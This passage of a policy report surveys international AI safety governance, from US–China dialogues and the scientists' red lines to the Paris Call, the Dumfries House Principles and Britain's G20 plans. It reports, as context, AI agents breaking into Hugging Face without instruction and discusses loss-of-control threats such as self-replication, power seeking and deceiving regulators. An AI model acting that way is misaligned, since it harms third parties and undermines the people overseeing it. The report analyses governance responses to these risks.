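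The institutes would have the most control in the first group, where they would write standards themselves and could later submit them to SC 42. Other countries might copy the standards, but some, China in particular, could reject them as illegitimate. The second group could build trust between the two leading AI powers but would exclude most other countries and much of civil society. In the third group, the institutes would advise their national standards bodies, which often lack deep expertise in AI and may depend on industry for it. The proposal treats the three groups as complementary, and each institute could take part in more than one.

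The existing network is closest to the first group, with Kenya added and without Germany and Italy as separate members. It has not attempted to set common safety thresholds, the example in the table. The proposal was based on the assumption that like-minded governments would find thresholds easier to agree on, which looks weaker now that the US government wants its institute to resist foreign regulation. Most institutes would also need a wider mandate and more staff. Agreeing on methods is more realistic for these members, and the results could still go to SC 42.

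Other proposals would change how the institutes work together. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* recommends a federation of national and regional institutes with common formats for reporting incidents, shared tests and a continuing record of what each institute can do. It calls for regional bodies, such as Africa's, to develop their own expertise, because methods from a few rich countries can miss how a model behaves elsewhere. The multilingual exercises support that point. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) also favours many overlapping bodies over a single world regulator, because the others can carry on if one fails. The network benefited from this overlap when Britain took over as coordinator while the American institute was changing direction.

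In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that independent federally funded research centres assess the NSA's classified tests, and that NIST publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners. Because these centres depend on government contracts, they would have less reason to be lenient than private auditors paid by developers. Representative Jay Obernolte wants Congress to make CAISI permanent. That would prevent a commerce secretary from reorganising CAISI again, but developers could still refuse its tests unless the law also gave it a right of access.

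## Official and unofficial talks between the United States and China

China is not part of the network of AI safety institutes, although its developers are the closest competitors of the American ones. Experts from the two countries have discussed the dangers of AI in unofficial meetings since 2019, and the governments held their first official talks on the subject in 2024. In September 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Neither government has bound itself by treaty, and no outside body checks what they do.

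### How track-two dialogue works

Track-two dialogue means talks between experts from different countries who do not formally represent their governments. Joseph Montville, an American diplomat, coined the phrase in 1981 to distinguish such talks from official diplomacy, or track one. The participants are usually academics, retired officials and company scientists. Organisers sometimes call the talks "track 1.5" when serving officials attend in a personal capacity.

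An expert at an unofficial meeting can suggest an idea without committing a government to it. An American researcher might propose that each country warn the other when an AI agent escapes from a test and gets into foreign computers. A Chinese colleague might reply that Beijing would never agree to name the company responsible, and the two might settle on a warning that identifies only the systems at risk. Both then brief officials at home, so each government learns, without having to ask, roughly what the other would accept. An idea can also reach government when a participant later takes an official job. Governments normally present such ideas as their own, which makes the influence of the talks hard to prove.

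Most Chinese participants in the unofficial talks work for state universities or institutes with close ties to the government. Their signatures on a joint statement are therefore stronger evidence of what Beijing might tolerate than an American professor's signature is evidence of Washington's position.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The best-known channel for discussing catastrophic risk is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which the non-profit Safe AI Forum organises. Its participants include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, who have all won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, also helped start the dialogues.

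At the first meeting, at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, participants called on developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In March 2024 the group met in Beijing and agreed on five red lines that no AI system should cross.

| Red line | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | Copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and help | Whether people must approve each step or only the whole project |
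| Power seeking | Acting to increase its own power and influence unduly | How much is undue |
| Weapons | Substantially increasing someone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction | Which existing tools to compare it with |
| Cyberattacks | Being able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial loss or similar harm | How large a loss is serious |
| Deception | Consistently misleading its designers or regulators about the other four | How testers would detect it |

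The red lines are about as precise as the early company frameworks, and no one is responsible for deciding when a system has crossed one. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. The cyber line is therefore no longer hypothetical, but whether the agents crossed it depends on what counts as serious harm.

Two later statements dealt with institutions. In Venice in September 2024, the group asked governments to agree on plans for AI emergencies, require developers to show that powerful models are safe, and fund research on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, it called for red lines that governments could verify, in effect conceding that the Beijing list was only a start.

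Other talks have focused on war. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University began a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019, led by a retired American general, John Allen, and a former Chinese vice foreign minister, Fu Ying. It produced a shared glossary of AI terms, which is useful when two governments are trying to define an "incident". In 2023 staff from American AI companies also met Chinese experts in Geneva, according to the *Financial Times*.

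### What the governments have said

The two governments have described most of their exchanges separately. The table compares their accounts.

| Occasion | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Candid and constructive; raised China's misuse of AI | Constructive; objected to American restrictions on its AI industry |
| Biden–Xi meeting in Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
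| Washington summit, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | An AI dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents |
| Shenzhen meeting, November 2026 | AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously | The two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control |

Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2023 to hold the Geneva talks. The talks produced no joint statement, and no second round followed before Biden left office. The Lima statement was more substantial because both governments published the same commitment. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so software that wrongly reports an incoming missile could still mislead the person who decides.

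US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the incident channel to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026 and kept controls on chip exports out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc (2026), *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The leaders approved it that week. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported that the two governments described the outcome in similar terms, except that the White House used "super intelligence" and said that both leaders had agreed to the term. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to World Journal's *中美11月將針對AI對話 央視旗下媒體提出3方向*. The difference would matter if Washington came to use the phrase only for the most powerful systems rather than for all AI, because the two texts would then cover different things.

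The two governments also disagree about when the AI dialogue began. China's commerce ministry said that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first session in September, under the two countries' mechanism for trade talks (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). The American side presented the November meeting as the first, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Placing AI under the trade talks means that two senior officials who meet often handle it, but it also exposes the dialogue to disputes over tariffs and chips. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

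InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* pointed out that the September announcement left out when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it and what each side would have to share. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for warning each other. The United States has no such federal reporting rule, and California's law would probably not have required a report on the Hugging Face attack. Even with a working channel to Beijing, Washington could therefore first learn of the next break-in from the press.

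In early October, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed three topics for the November dialogue in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: a common way to classify and grade risks, rules on reporting incidents, and a place for more countries in the discussion. The reporting rules were the most demanding item, covering deadlines, the information to share, and what should happen to a side that failed to report. Bessent had a different emphasis, saying in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, also argued that the next subject should be what developers must do before release.

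The two sides confirmed the next session for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. By the start of December neither government appeared to have published an account of it, so it is unclear whether the meeting took place, and no result is known.

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", while the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported a more general remark by Xi about human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). No written statement from the talks contained the military agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that Washington has not explained whether a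 commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. Requiring approval for every strike would restrict many weapons now in development, while requiring it only for the whole operation would restrict almost none.

### Did the experts' talks cause the official ones?

Several official steps resemble earlier unofficial proposals. To show that the proposals caused these steps, a historian would want evidence that officials got the ideas from the experts and acted on them, and some reason to think the officials would not have reached the same ideas anyway.

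The Lima statement repeated existing American policy. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions, and Britain and France had taken the same position. It is less clear why China agreed to the statement. Fu Ying's group had discussed military AI for years, and its Chinese participants may well have made the idea more familiar in Beijing, but Chinese officials have not publicly credited them.

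The timing gives some reason to think that unofficial diplomacy contributed to the Geneva talks. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, met Xi in Beijing in July 2023. That October, he and the political scientist Graham Allison publicly called for American and Chinese leaders to discuss AI, and Biden and Xi agreed to do so a month later. Kissinger had unusual access to Xi, so some influence is plausible. But Biden's staff were already preparing for the November summit and had their own reasons to raise the subject.

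The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is a simpler explanation for the 2026 incident channel than the emergency planning that scientists recommended in Venice, which the channel resembles. Bessent proposed the channel two months after the attack, when any government would have seen the danger of a similar accident abroad. Yuyuan Tantian consulted core participants in the track-two talks and Jerry McNerney, the state senator behind California's new auditing scheme, who suggested that California could start cooperation while Washington moved more slowly. But these conversations appeared in print after the leaders had agreed. A Brookings discussion of practical ways to run the dialogue, covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), also came after the summit. The experts may have helped to fill in the agenda for an agreement that officials had already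 made.

### The Pugwash precedent

Historians have much better evidence about informal talks during the Cold War than about those on AI. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. The meetings continued every year or so, and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995 with one of its founders, the physicist Joseph Rotblat.

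By 1962, talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on banning nuclear tests had stalled because the United States wanted inspectors on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union feared spies. At a Pugwash meeting in London that September, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic stations, soon known as "black boxes", that would record earth tremors without foreign staff. The unofficial proposal reached the top of both governments within three months, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered President Kennedy three such stations in December. The governments still could not agree on the number of inspections, so the 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground.

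Pugwash also helped to change Soviet thinking on missile defence. From 1964 American scientists argued there and in a smaller joint study group that defences would lead each side to build more missiles. Soviet leaders at first found it absurd to give up missile defences, but in 1972 they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista used Soviet archives and interviews to show how scientists with access to the leadership brought such arguments to it. He found that their influence rose and fell with that access, which they lost when their patrons lost power.

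Private contacts also improved verification. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put American seismometers near the main Soviet nuclear test site. The project showed that monitoring inside the Soviet Union was possible, and within two years the two governments were measuring explosions at each other's sites.

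All these talks contributed methods and arguments to treaties, which then made the obligations binding. The precedent therefore supports track-two dialogue as a way to prepare for binding rules, but it is little evidence of whether such dialogue can work without them. AI also differs from nuclear testing in how easily it can be monitored. A large underground explosion shakes the ground even if the country responsible wants to keep it secret, but nobody has found an equally reliable signal of a dangerous training run.

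### China's own standards and company pledges

China's informal standards are more closely tied to the state than Western ones. Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes national cybersecurity standards, published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The framework separates risks built into the technology from risks in how people use it, and lists loss of human control among them. The second version also grades risks by a system's use, abilities and scale. Like the NIST framework, it is voluntary and does not set a level of risk at which a developer must stop.

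TC260's rules for chatbots are much more exact. Its February 2024 document on generative AI services called for providers to test a sample of at least 1,000 questions and get acceptable answers to 90 per cent, and for the model to refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set that it should not answer. The document was formally only technical guidance, but a company needed regulators' approval to offer a chatbot to the public, and its safety assessment followed this text, so in practice it could hardly ignore the thresholds. A national standard replaced the document in 2025. Western safety frameworks rarely contain thresholds this clear. The Chinese rules, however, mostly concern forbidden content, beginning with material that threatens the state, and barely cover whether a model could help someone build a pathogen.

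In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance, an association linked to the industry ministry. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, which had stayed out of the Seoul commitments. They promised to set up safety teams, test models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models, and research frontier risks. The testing and security promises closely resemble those that American companies made to Biden in 2023. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Chinese ones do not include setting thresholds for intolerable risk or halting development if companies cannot stay below them.

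In July 2025 the state-supported Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published the nearest Chinese equivalent to a Western safety framework, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for risks they considered unacceptable. The best-known Chinese companies were slower to publish anything similar. Chinese and American developers therefore have similar practices on paper, which would make a common text easier to draft. But Chinese regulators can make companies comply with a voluntary document much more easily than American officials can, and outsiders can learn less about whether Chinese companies have complied.

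### The case for a conditional treaty

A conditional AI safety treaty would require states to stop the most dangerous AI development only if an agreed warning sign appeared. In their 2025 review of proposals, Scholefield, Martin and Barten recommend oversight of all training above a set amount of computing power, with audits of models, security and company governance. A network of AI safety institutes could pause a project if the risk was unacceptable.

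1. Advanced AI could escape human control or help people to kill on a large scale, and the harm would cross borders.
2. A country that stops alone does not remove the danger while its rival continues.
3. Once the danger was clear, each government would prefer a joint halt to a race.
4. Tests can show that the danger point is near.
5. Each side can tell whether the other has stopped.
6. Cheating would not pay.

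If all six premises hold, governments should sign early, because they give up little now by promising a halt that may never happen. Many experts, including people who run the leading companies, accept the first premise, but Trump has called the technology "almost completely good". Supporters and opponents mostly agree on the second.

The main point of dispute is whether governments that see AI as a source of lasting military advantage would prefer to win even at some risk. Test evidence is also weaker than most proposals admit. The safety institutes' joint cyber tests showed that a score can depend on how testers count software faults. A state that wanted to continue development would find an expert to dispute almost any result.

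Supporters have a fairly good answer on verification, at least for the largest training runs. These need a lot of electricity and many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Inspectors could count chips, compare their records with a site's power use and examine samples of the work. The method works less well beyond those runs, because developers can improve a finished model with much less computing power, and a data centre that trains a model looks the same from outside as one that serves customers. Inspectors would also see commercial and military secrets. The American investigation into alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to China suggests that governments don't always know where the chips are.

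A small calculation shows how the last two premises depend on each other. Suppose a joint halt is worth 3 to each country, an open race is worth 1, and secretly continuing while the other stops is worth 5. Let *q* be the chance that the other side discovers the cheating in time and resumes, which returns both to the race. The cheat can expect

5 × (1 − *q*) + 1 × *q* = 5 − 4*q*

and so does better by stopping if *q* is above 0.5. If secret success were worth 10, *q* would have to exceed about 0.78. Better inspection helps, but so does changing what leaders think the prize is. If they believed that a system beyond human control would harm its owner too, secret success could be worth less than 3, and neither side would have a reason to cheat. Persuading them of that is a job that track-two talks could do, as the scientists at Pugwash did for missile defence.

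A state that signs an agreement early can still be tempted to leave it later. Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause before the pledge had required it to do anything, and a state could do the same. A treaty would at least require notice, as when the United States gave six months' warning before leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. A company, by contrast, can revise its framework and explain afterwards.

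### The case for informal understandings

Kyle Chan of Brookings considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to an AFP report in The Straits Times. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks September's limited results may be close to as much as the relationship allows. He thinks America leads, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to freeze the race. A US treaty also needs approval from two-thirds of the senators present. Trump has rejected "any form of globalist regulation", although he said after Shenzhen that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

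Informal arms control has sometimes achieved a lot. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and destroy many of them. Mikhail Gorbachev answered with similar steps eight days later. Together they removed thousands of weapons without a treaty. But both armies had little further use for those weapons, and without inspections no one could check Washington's later accusation that Russia had not finished the job.

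The incident channel has a fair chance of working on these terms, because a country whose runaway agent enters a foreign hospital network will badly want the other side to believe it was an accident. But governments may not use the channel when relations are at their worst. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. It might help that the two countries also promised faster work on military crisis communications at the September summit, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

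A shared limit on training is harder to sustain informally, since each country gains by exceeding it and neither could tell whether the other had. The governments could still test the fifth premise before they negotiate a limit. Following the model of the 1986 seismometers, American and Chinese scientists could try out chip counts and power readings at one civilian data centre in each country, with no military work on the site and no commitment to stop anything.

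## The Hiroshima process, the Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

Larger groups of governments and companies have also issued joint declarations on AI safety. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, published a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. In November 2026 six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security, and in December King Charles III launched ten principles that leading developers helped write. None of these texts is legally binding. Only the G7 code has a working system for companies to report what they do, and nobody verifies their reports.

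### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

The G7 leaders began the Hiroshima process at their May 2023 summit in Hiroshima, Japan. Officials from the seven countries and the EU negotiated its code of conduct and asked companies and other groups for comments, but governments had the final say on the wording. The code appeared on 30 October 2023 and lists 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. Under the code, developers should test models with outside help, look for misuse after release, publish what the models can and cannot do, share information about incidents and protect model weights. Much of this matches the pledges that President Biden had obtained from AI companies three months earlier. The code adds that companies should disclose their risk management policies and help to develop international technical standards.

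The code lists dangers such as help with weapons and models that copy themselves, but it sets no thresholds for them, and each government may apply it in its own way. That flexibility made it easy to support. In May 2024, Japan launched a group of supporting countries with 49 initial members, most of which had no frontier developer to apply the code to.

The G7 leaders also promised to find a way to monitor companies. They worked with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries that compares its members' policies. In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire in seven parts, covering identifying risks; managing them and securing systems; reporting on models; governance and incidents; marking AI content; safety research; and benefits to society. A developer whose model has strong hacking skills, for example, would explain how it tests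 for those skills and whether outsiders take part. It would not have to disclose the model's scores, because the questions are about procedures.

The OECD publishes companies' answers to the questionnaire on a public website and asks for yearly updates. Companies face no penalty for skipping it, and those that answer can truthfully report doing very little.

Twenty organisations reported in the first round, in April 2025. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta or xAI. Many of the others were Japanese companies such as NTT, NEC and Fujitsu, probably because their government had sponsored the process. The OECD reviewed the answers in *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025) and found that large technology companies had more advanced methods than smaller organisations. Many respondents attacked their own models to look for flaws, but few outside the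 largest companies had tools for marking AI-generated content.

These findings come from volunteers describing themselves, so they probably make the industry look more careful than it is. The shared questions are still an improvement on the 2023 White House pledges, because anyone can now compare two companies' answers to the same question. Wang and colleagues had to search company websites for evidence on the pledges.

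### From Bletchley to New Delhi

While the G7 worked on its code, Britain started a series of AI summits whose hosts invited more countries, including China. The table compares what governments agreed at each summit.

| Summit | Who signed | Notable absences | What the text offered on severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None of the main AI powers | Cooperation to identify and understand them, and act "as appropriate" |
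| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | Work on shared thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | 61 countries at first | United States, United Kingdom | A note of the earlier voluntary commitments |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and international organisations | None of the main AI powers | Safe and trusted AI as one of seven themes |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) contained few firm promises, but the United States and China both accepted that frontier models could be dangerous. The Seoul ministers' statement was the most demanding text of the series. It gave examples of possible severe risks, such as a model that helps someone make a chemical weapon or evades human oversight, and governments were to prepare proposals on thresholds before the next summit. Companies separately committed to publish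 safety frameworks by the same deadline.

The official programme in Paris included little on either subject. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reported that participating organisations had to hold their presentations on company safety frameworks in nearby hotels. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* criticised the organisers for leaving out any follow-up with the companies that had promised frameworks by that date. The final statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, only noted the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits.

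Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris* lists China, France and India among the signatories. Britain and the United States refused to sign, for different reasons. Britain thought the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and neglected national security, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*, while Vice President JD Vance warned that restricting AI would help established companies and paralyse a promising technology. A firmer text might have won over Britain but not the United States.

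Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, quoted in Deccan Herald's *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*, thought the summit should have turned the voluntary commitments into compulsory safety tests. In New Delhi a year later, the United States, Britain and China signed a declaration mostly about access to AI and its benefits.

The number of signatories tripled as the language on severe risks weakened. Weaker language was only part of the reason, because the later hosts also invited more countries and chose subjects that mattered more to those countries. The change of US administration in January 2025 would have made it difficult to agree on another text like Seoul's anyway.

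### The Paris Call

The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 brought severe risks back into declarations. At the UN General Assembly in September, 20 countries, including Canada, Germany, South Africa and Turkey, called on governments to explore a new international body that could write standards, make verification possible and bring governments together once AI reaches certain levels of capability (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). On the same day, President Trump told the assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

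France's president, Emmanuel Macron, tried convening a smaller group that included companies. On 9 November about 50 people met, some by video. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the researcher Yoshua Bengio and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The meeting ended with the signing of the Paris Call.

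Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), citing the Canadian prime minister's office, lists the signatories. The countries are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. OpenAI signed alongside the company its agents had attacked in July. Four non-profit organisations also signed, including SaferAI, which had graded company safety frameworks the year before.

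Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting but are not on the official list of supporters. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counted Japan among the first supporters, but the official list is more likely to be right. It also fits better with the position of Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, who stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. BetaKit noted that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed either. The call remains open to new signatories.

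Developers promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models. The signatories will draw on the international network of AI safety institutes to write a common framework for these evaluations, and will concentrate on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in one public repository. The repository could be the call's most useful product, because the American testing centre stopped publishing its reviews in 2026 and most of the British institute's results remain private. But if developers decide what counts as sensitive, they could withhold the most important results.

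The signatories agreed to strengthen early warnings and the reporting of serious incidents, and governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers. If another company's agents broke into Hugging Face, that company should now warn the others. But the signatories have agreed only to study a special mechanism for cooperation, so no dedicated body exists to receive the warning or pass it on. The EU's code of practice is much more exact, setting deadlines in days for the developers that follow it.

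Developers promised to have ways of interrupting their systems. OpenAI could do this for a model on its own servers by cutting off access. Mistral and Black Forest Labs let anyone download some of their models, and they cannot switch off a copy on somebody else's computer. For such models, the promise can only work if the developer applies it before release.

Governments took on their own task of clarifying who is liable when AI causes large-scale harm, including across borders. This could eventually matter more to companies than the rest of the call because it could cost them money.

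The communiqué from the Élysée, the French president's office, gave no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text, but that voluntary promises had failed before and would fail again without regulators to follow up on them. The EU's AI Office could have done some of that follow-up, but the Élysée listed no official EU representative among the participants.

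The governments' September statement was more ambitious than the Paris Call because it proposed an institution that could verify what developers do. The Paris Call, which the developers had to sign as well, only commits its signatories to considering a new mechanism. In return for the softer text, Macron got specific commitments from companies whose models the institution would have had to inspect.

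### The Dumfries House Principles

The King's initiative involved more of the large developers, but they were asked to do less. In September 2026 he invited technology executives and others to Dumfries House, a stately home in Ayrshire, Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that promotes transatlantic relations, then ran further confidential talks. Its house had also hosted the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2023. The foundation published the results on 4 December, when the King held a reception at Buckingham Palace.

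Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic helped to develop the text, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). Confidential talks make it easier for rivals to speak frankly, but they also mean that outsiders can't tell which stricter proposals the group rejected. The document's main points are:

- AI must serve people and the environment
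- AI is an essential engine of human progress
- prudence at the frontier is common sense
- AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design
- humans must stay in control of the technology
- humans must genuinely make decisions to kill, convict, or deny someone care or liberty
- technical power gives nobody a right to govern
- developers and deployers share responsibility for foreseeable harms
- society should share the benefits and burdens fairly
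- AI should expand opportunities for fulfilling work and education

The document is most specific about red lines. It calls for international agreement on biological weapons, AI that replicates itself and attacks on critical systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026). All three resemble red lines that Chinese and Western scientists proposed in Beijing in 2024. An agreement between governments makes sense, since no company can bind its rivals. The companies could adopt the same limits in their own safety frameworks immediately, but the principles do not commit them to doing so.

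Reports differ on how far the companies committed themselves. LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* said they had agreed on the principles, and The National called the guidelines "industry-backed". Freedom Bunker, a minor outlet, reported that no company had formally signed. Royal sources told the news agency PA that the companies had shown voluntary support by helping to draft the principles and attending the reception. The organiser's own account, the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), also suggests that the companies supported the principles without signing them. It lists companies as participants but not as signatories, and reports that George Osborne of OpenAI "welcomed" the principles.

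The companies most likely supported the text without signing it. This would matter in a deception case, because attending a reception does not commit a company to anything. Even a signature would have added little, since words such as "prudence" describe an attitude rather than a requirement that a company could fail to meet.

The broad wording also let people who disagree about regulation support the same text. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued at the September meeting for making each company responsible for safe deployment rather than coordinating a pause. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who wants international standards, praised the principles because they look "beyond regulation" to questions about values. The foundation did not intend to design a regulatory system, so judging the principles as a failed law would be unfair.

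| | Hiroshima code | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the text came about | G7 governments and the EU negotiated it | France convened governments, companies and researchers | A charity ran confidential talks with companies and others |
| How companies take part | They may answer the OECD's questionnaire | They sign | They helped to write it, apparently without signing |
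| Main request about dangerous models | Assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life | Allow independent tests, warn of incidents, be able to shut systems down | Be prudent, and support international red lines |
| Follow-up | Public reports, updated yearly | A planned public repository and perhaps a cooperation mechanism | No reports required |

### Britain's plan for Manchester

The British government wants a more substantial agreement from the G20, a group of the largest economies that includes the United States and China. Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States in December 2026. NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN in September he would seek "a single set of global principles and standards" on AI. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that he wanted G20 leaders to agree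 a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027.

IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four safeguards that Burnham proposed. People would keep control of AI systems and be able to intervene. Developers would disclose risks and report incidents. Independent experts would assess how well companies manage those risks, and the public would share in the benefits. All four already appeared in some form in the Hiroshima code or the Paris Call. The new element would be the international technical standards that the British AI Security Institute plans to propose before the G20 meets near Miami in December.

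Burnham's model is the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small G20 working groups drew up principles that each country then carried out, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026). In a 2009 declaration in Pittsburgh, G20 leaders agreed that by the end of 2012 banks should send standard derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something like an interest rate, through clearing houses that absorb losses if one side fails. A new body, the Financial Stability Board, published regular reports on each country's progress. The United States began to enforce the rule in 2013 and the EU in 2016, both after the deadline. Both already had financial regulators who could make banks obey.

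Burnham's safeguards do not yet include a duty or date that exact. Few G20 members have a regulator with power over frontier models, and the British institute tests them only with the developers' consent. The Manchester text would also be another declaration. WSOC-TV, carrying an Associated Press report, wrote that leaders would "ratify" it, but G20 leaders normally endorse political statements, and their agreements bind nobody until countries pass laws.

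The G20 also moved in the opposite direction in September 2026, when all its members endorsed the Carolina Principles, American guidelines for regulating AI sector by sector and avoiding new AI regulators, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. Trump planned to have leaders adopt them formally at the Miami summit. The principles are compatible with part of Burnham's plan, because existing bodies could assess developers. But the American government that wrote them is unlikely to accept compulsory inspections a year later.

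Britain could go ahead without full agreement. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, summarising an analysis by Politico, quotes a senior figure familiar with the British discussions who favours something like a "coalition of the willing". According to the analysis, few people know what form the compact will take, and Britain will probably start with private talks. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* describes a recent precedent for proceeding without Washington: the G20 issued a 2025 declaration covering AI after the United States stayed away from the Johannesburg summit. But that declaration dealt mainly with development and fair access. A safety compact without the United States and China would leave out the governments with direct power over almost all frontier developers.

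Time is the other difficulty. The British institute warned Burnham that AI could improve faster than people's ability to control it, though it was highly uncertain about this. It also warned that no reliable evidence showed current safety techniques would work on much more capable systems. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait until the Manchester summit to act, according to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* (2026). Some governments have started this work in pairs. In October, Britain and Canada agreed to develop AI security standards that other countries could recognise, and to consider testing models together (The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026)).
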